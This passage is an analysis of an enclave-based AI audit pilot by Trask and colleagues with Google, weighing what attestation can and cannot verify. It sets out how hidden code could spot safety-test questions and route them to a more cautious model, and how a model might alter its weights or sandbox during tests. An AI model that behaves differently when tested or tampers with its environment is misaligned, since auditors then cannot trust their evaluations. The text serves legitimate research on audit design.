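Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the design. Some of Google's inference code used proprietary functions, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild the guest operating system and get the same measurement, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but it had to trust Google, which owned the model, operated the machine and carried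 out part of the verification.

Trask and colleagues argue that, for enclaves in general, a cloud provider could break the guarantees only by colluding with the hardware manufacturer. TEE.fail and *DDRop* contradict this for the type of hardware Trask and colleagues used. An operator with physical access to a TDX server could forge reports with inexpensive equipment and no help from Intel. Nothing suggests that Google did so, and a large company would risk a great deal by trying. But the auditor must then rely on Google's incentives and internal controls as well as the enclave.

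Control-flow attestation would add less here than in ordinary cloud computing. It assumes that the program's author is honest and that an attacker makes the program depart from the author's intentions, but in an audit the author may be cheating. Suppose the company's hidden code recognizes questions that look like a safety test and sends them to a more cautious model. That branch is in the program's control-flow graph, so both a graph check and a path check would accept it. The auditor would have to read the code to find it. The approved list would not necessarily help either, because ordinary matrix operations are enough to recognize a test question.

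A trace could still show that nobody hijacked the program to call a function outside the list, but both sides would need to trust a verifier inside the enclave to build the graph from the hidden code and release only a verdict. If the company supplied the graph, it could permit every jump it might need.

Launch attestation can't detect a model altering its weights or its sandbox while it runs, because the launch measurement stays the same when something in memory changes. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help in tests of very capable models because such tampering would make the enclave's hash stop matching and the machine would stop immediately. To stop a model this way, the enclave would need a monitor that watches the relevant memory while the model runs, and that the model can't reach.
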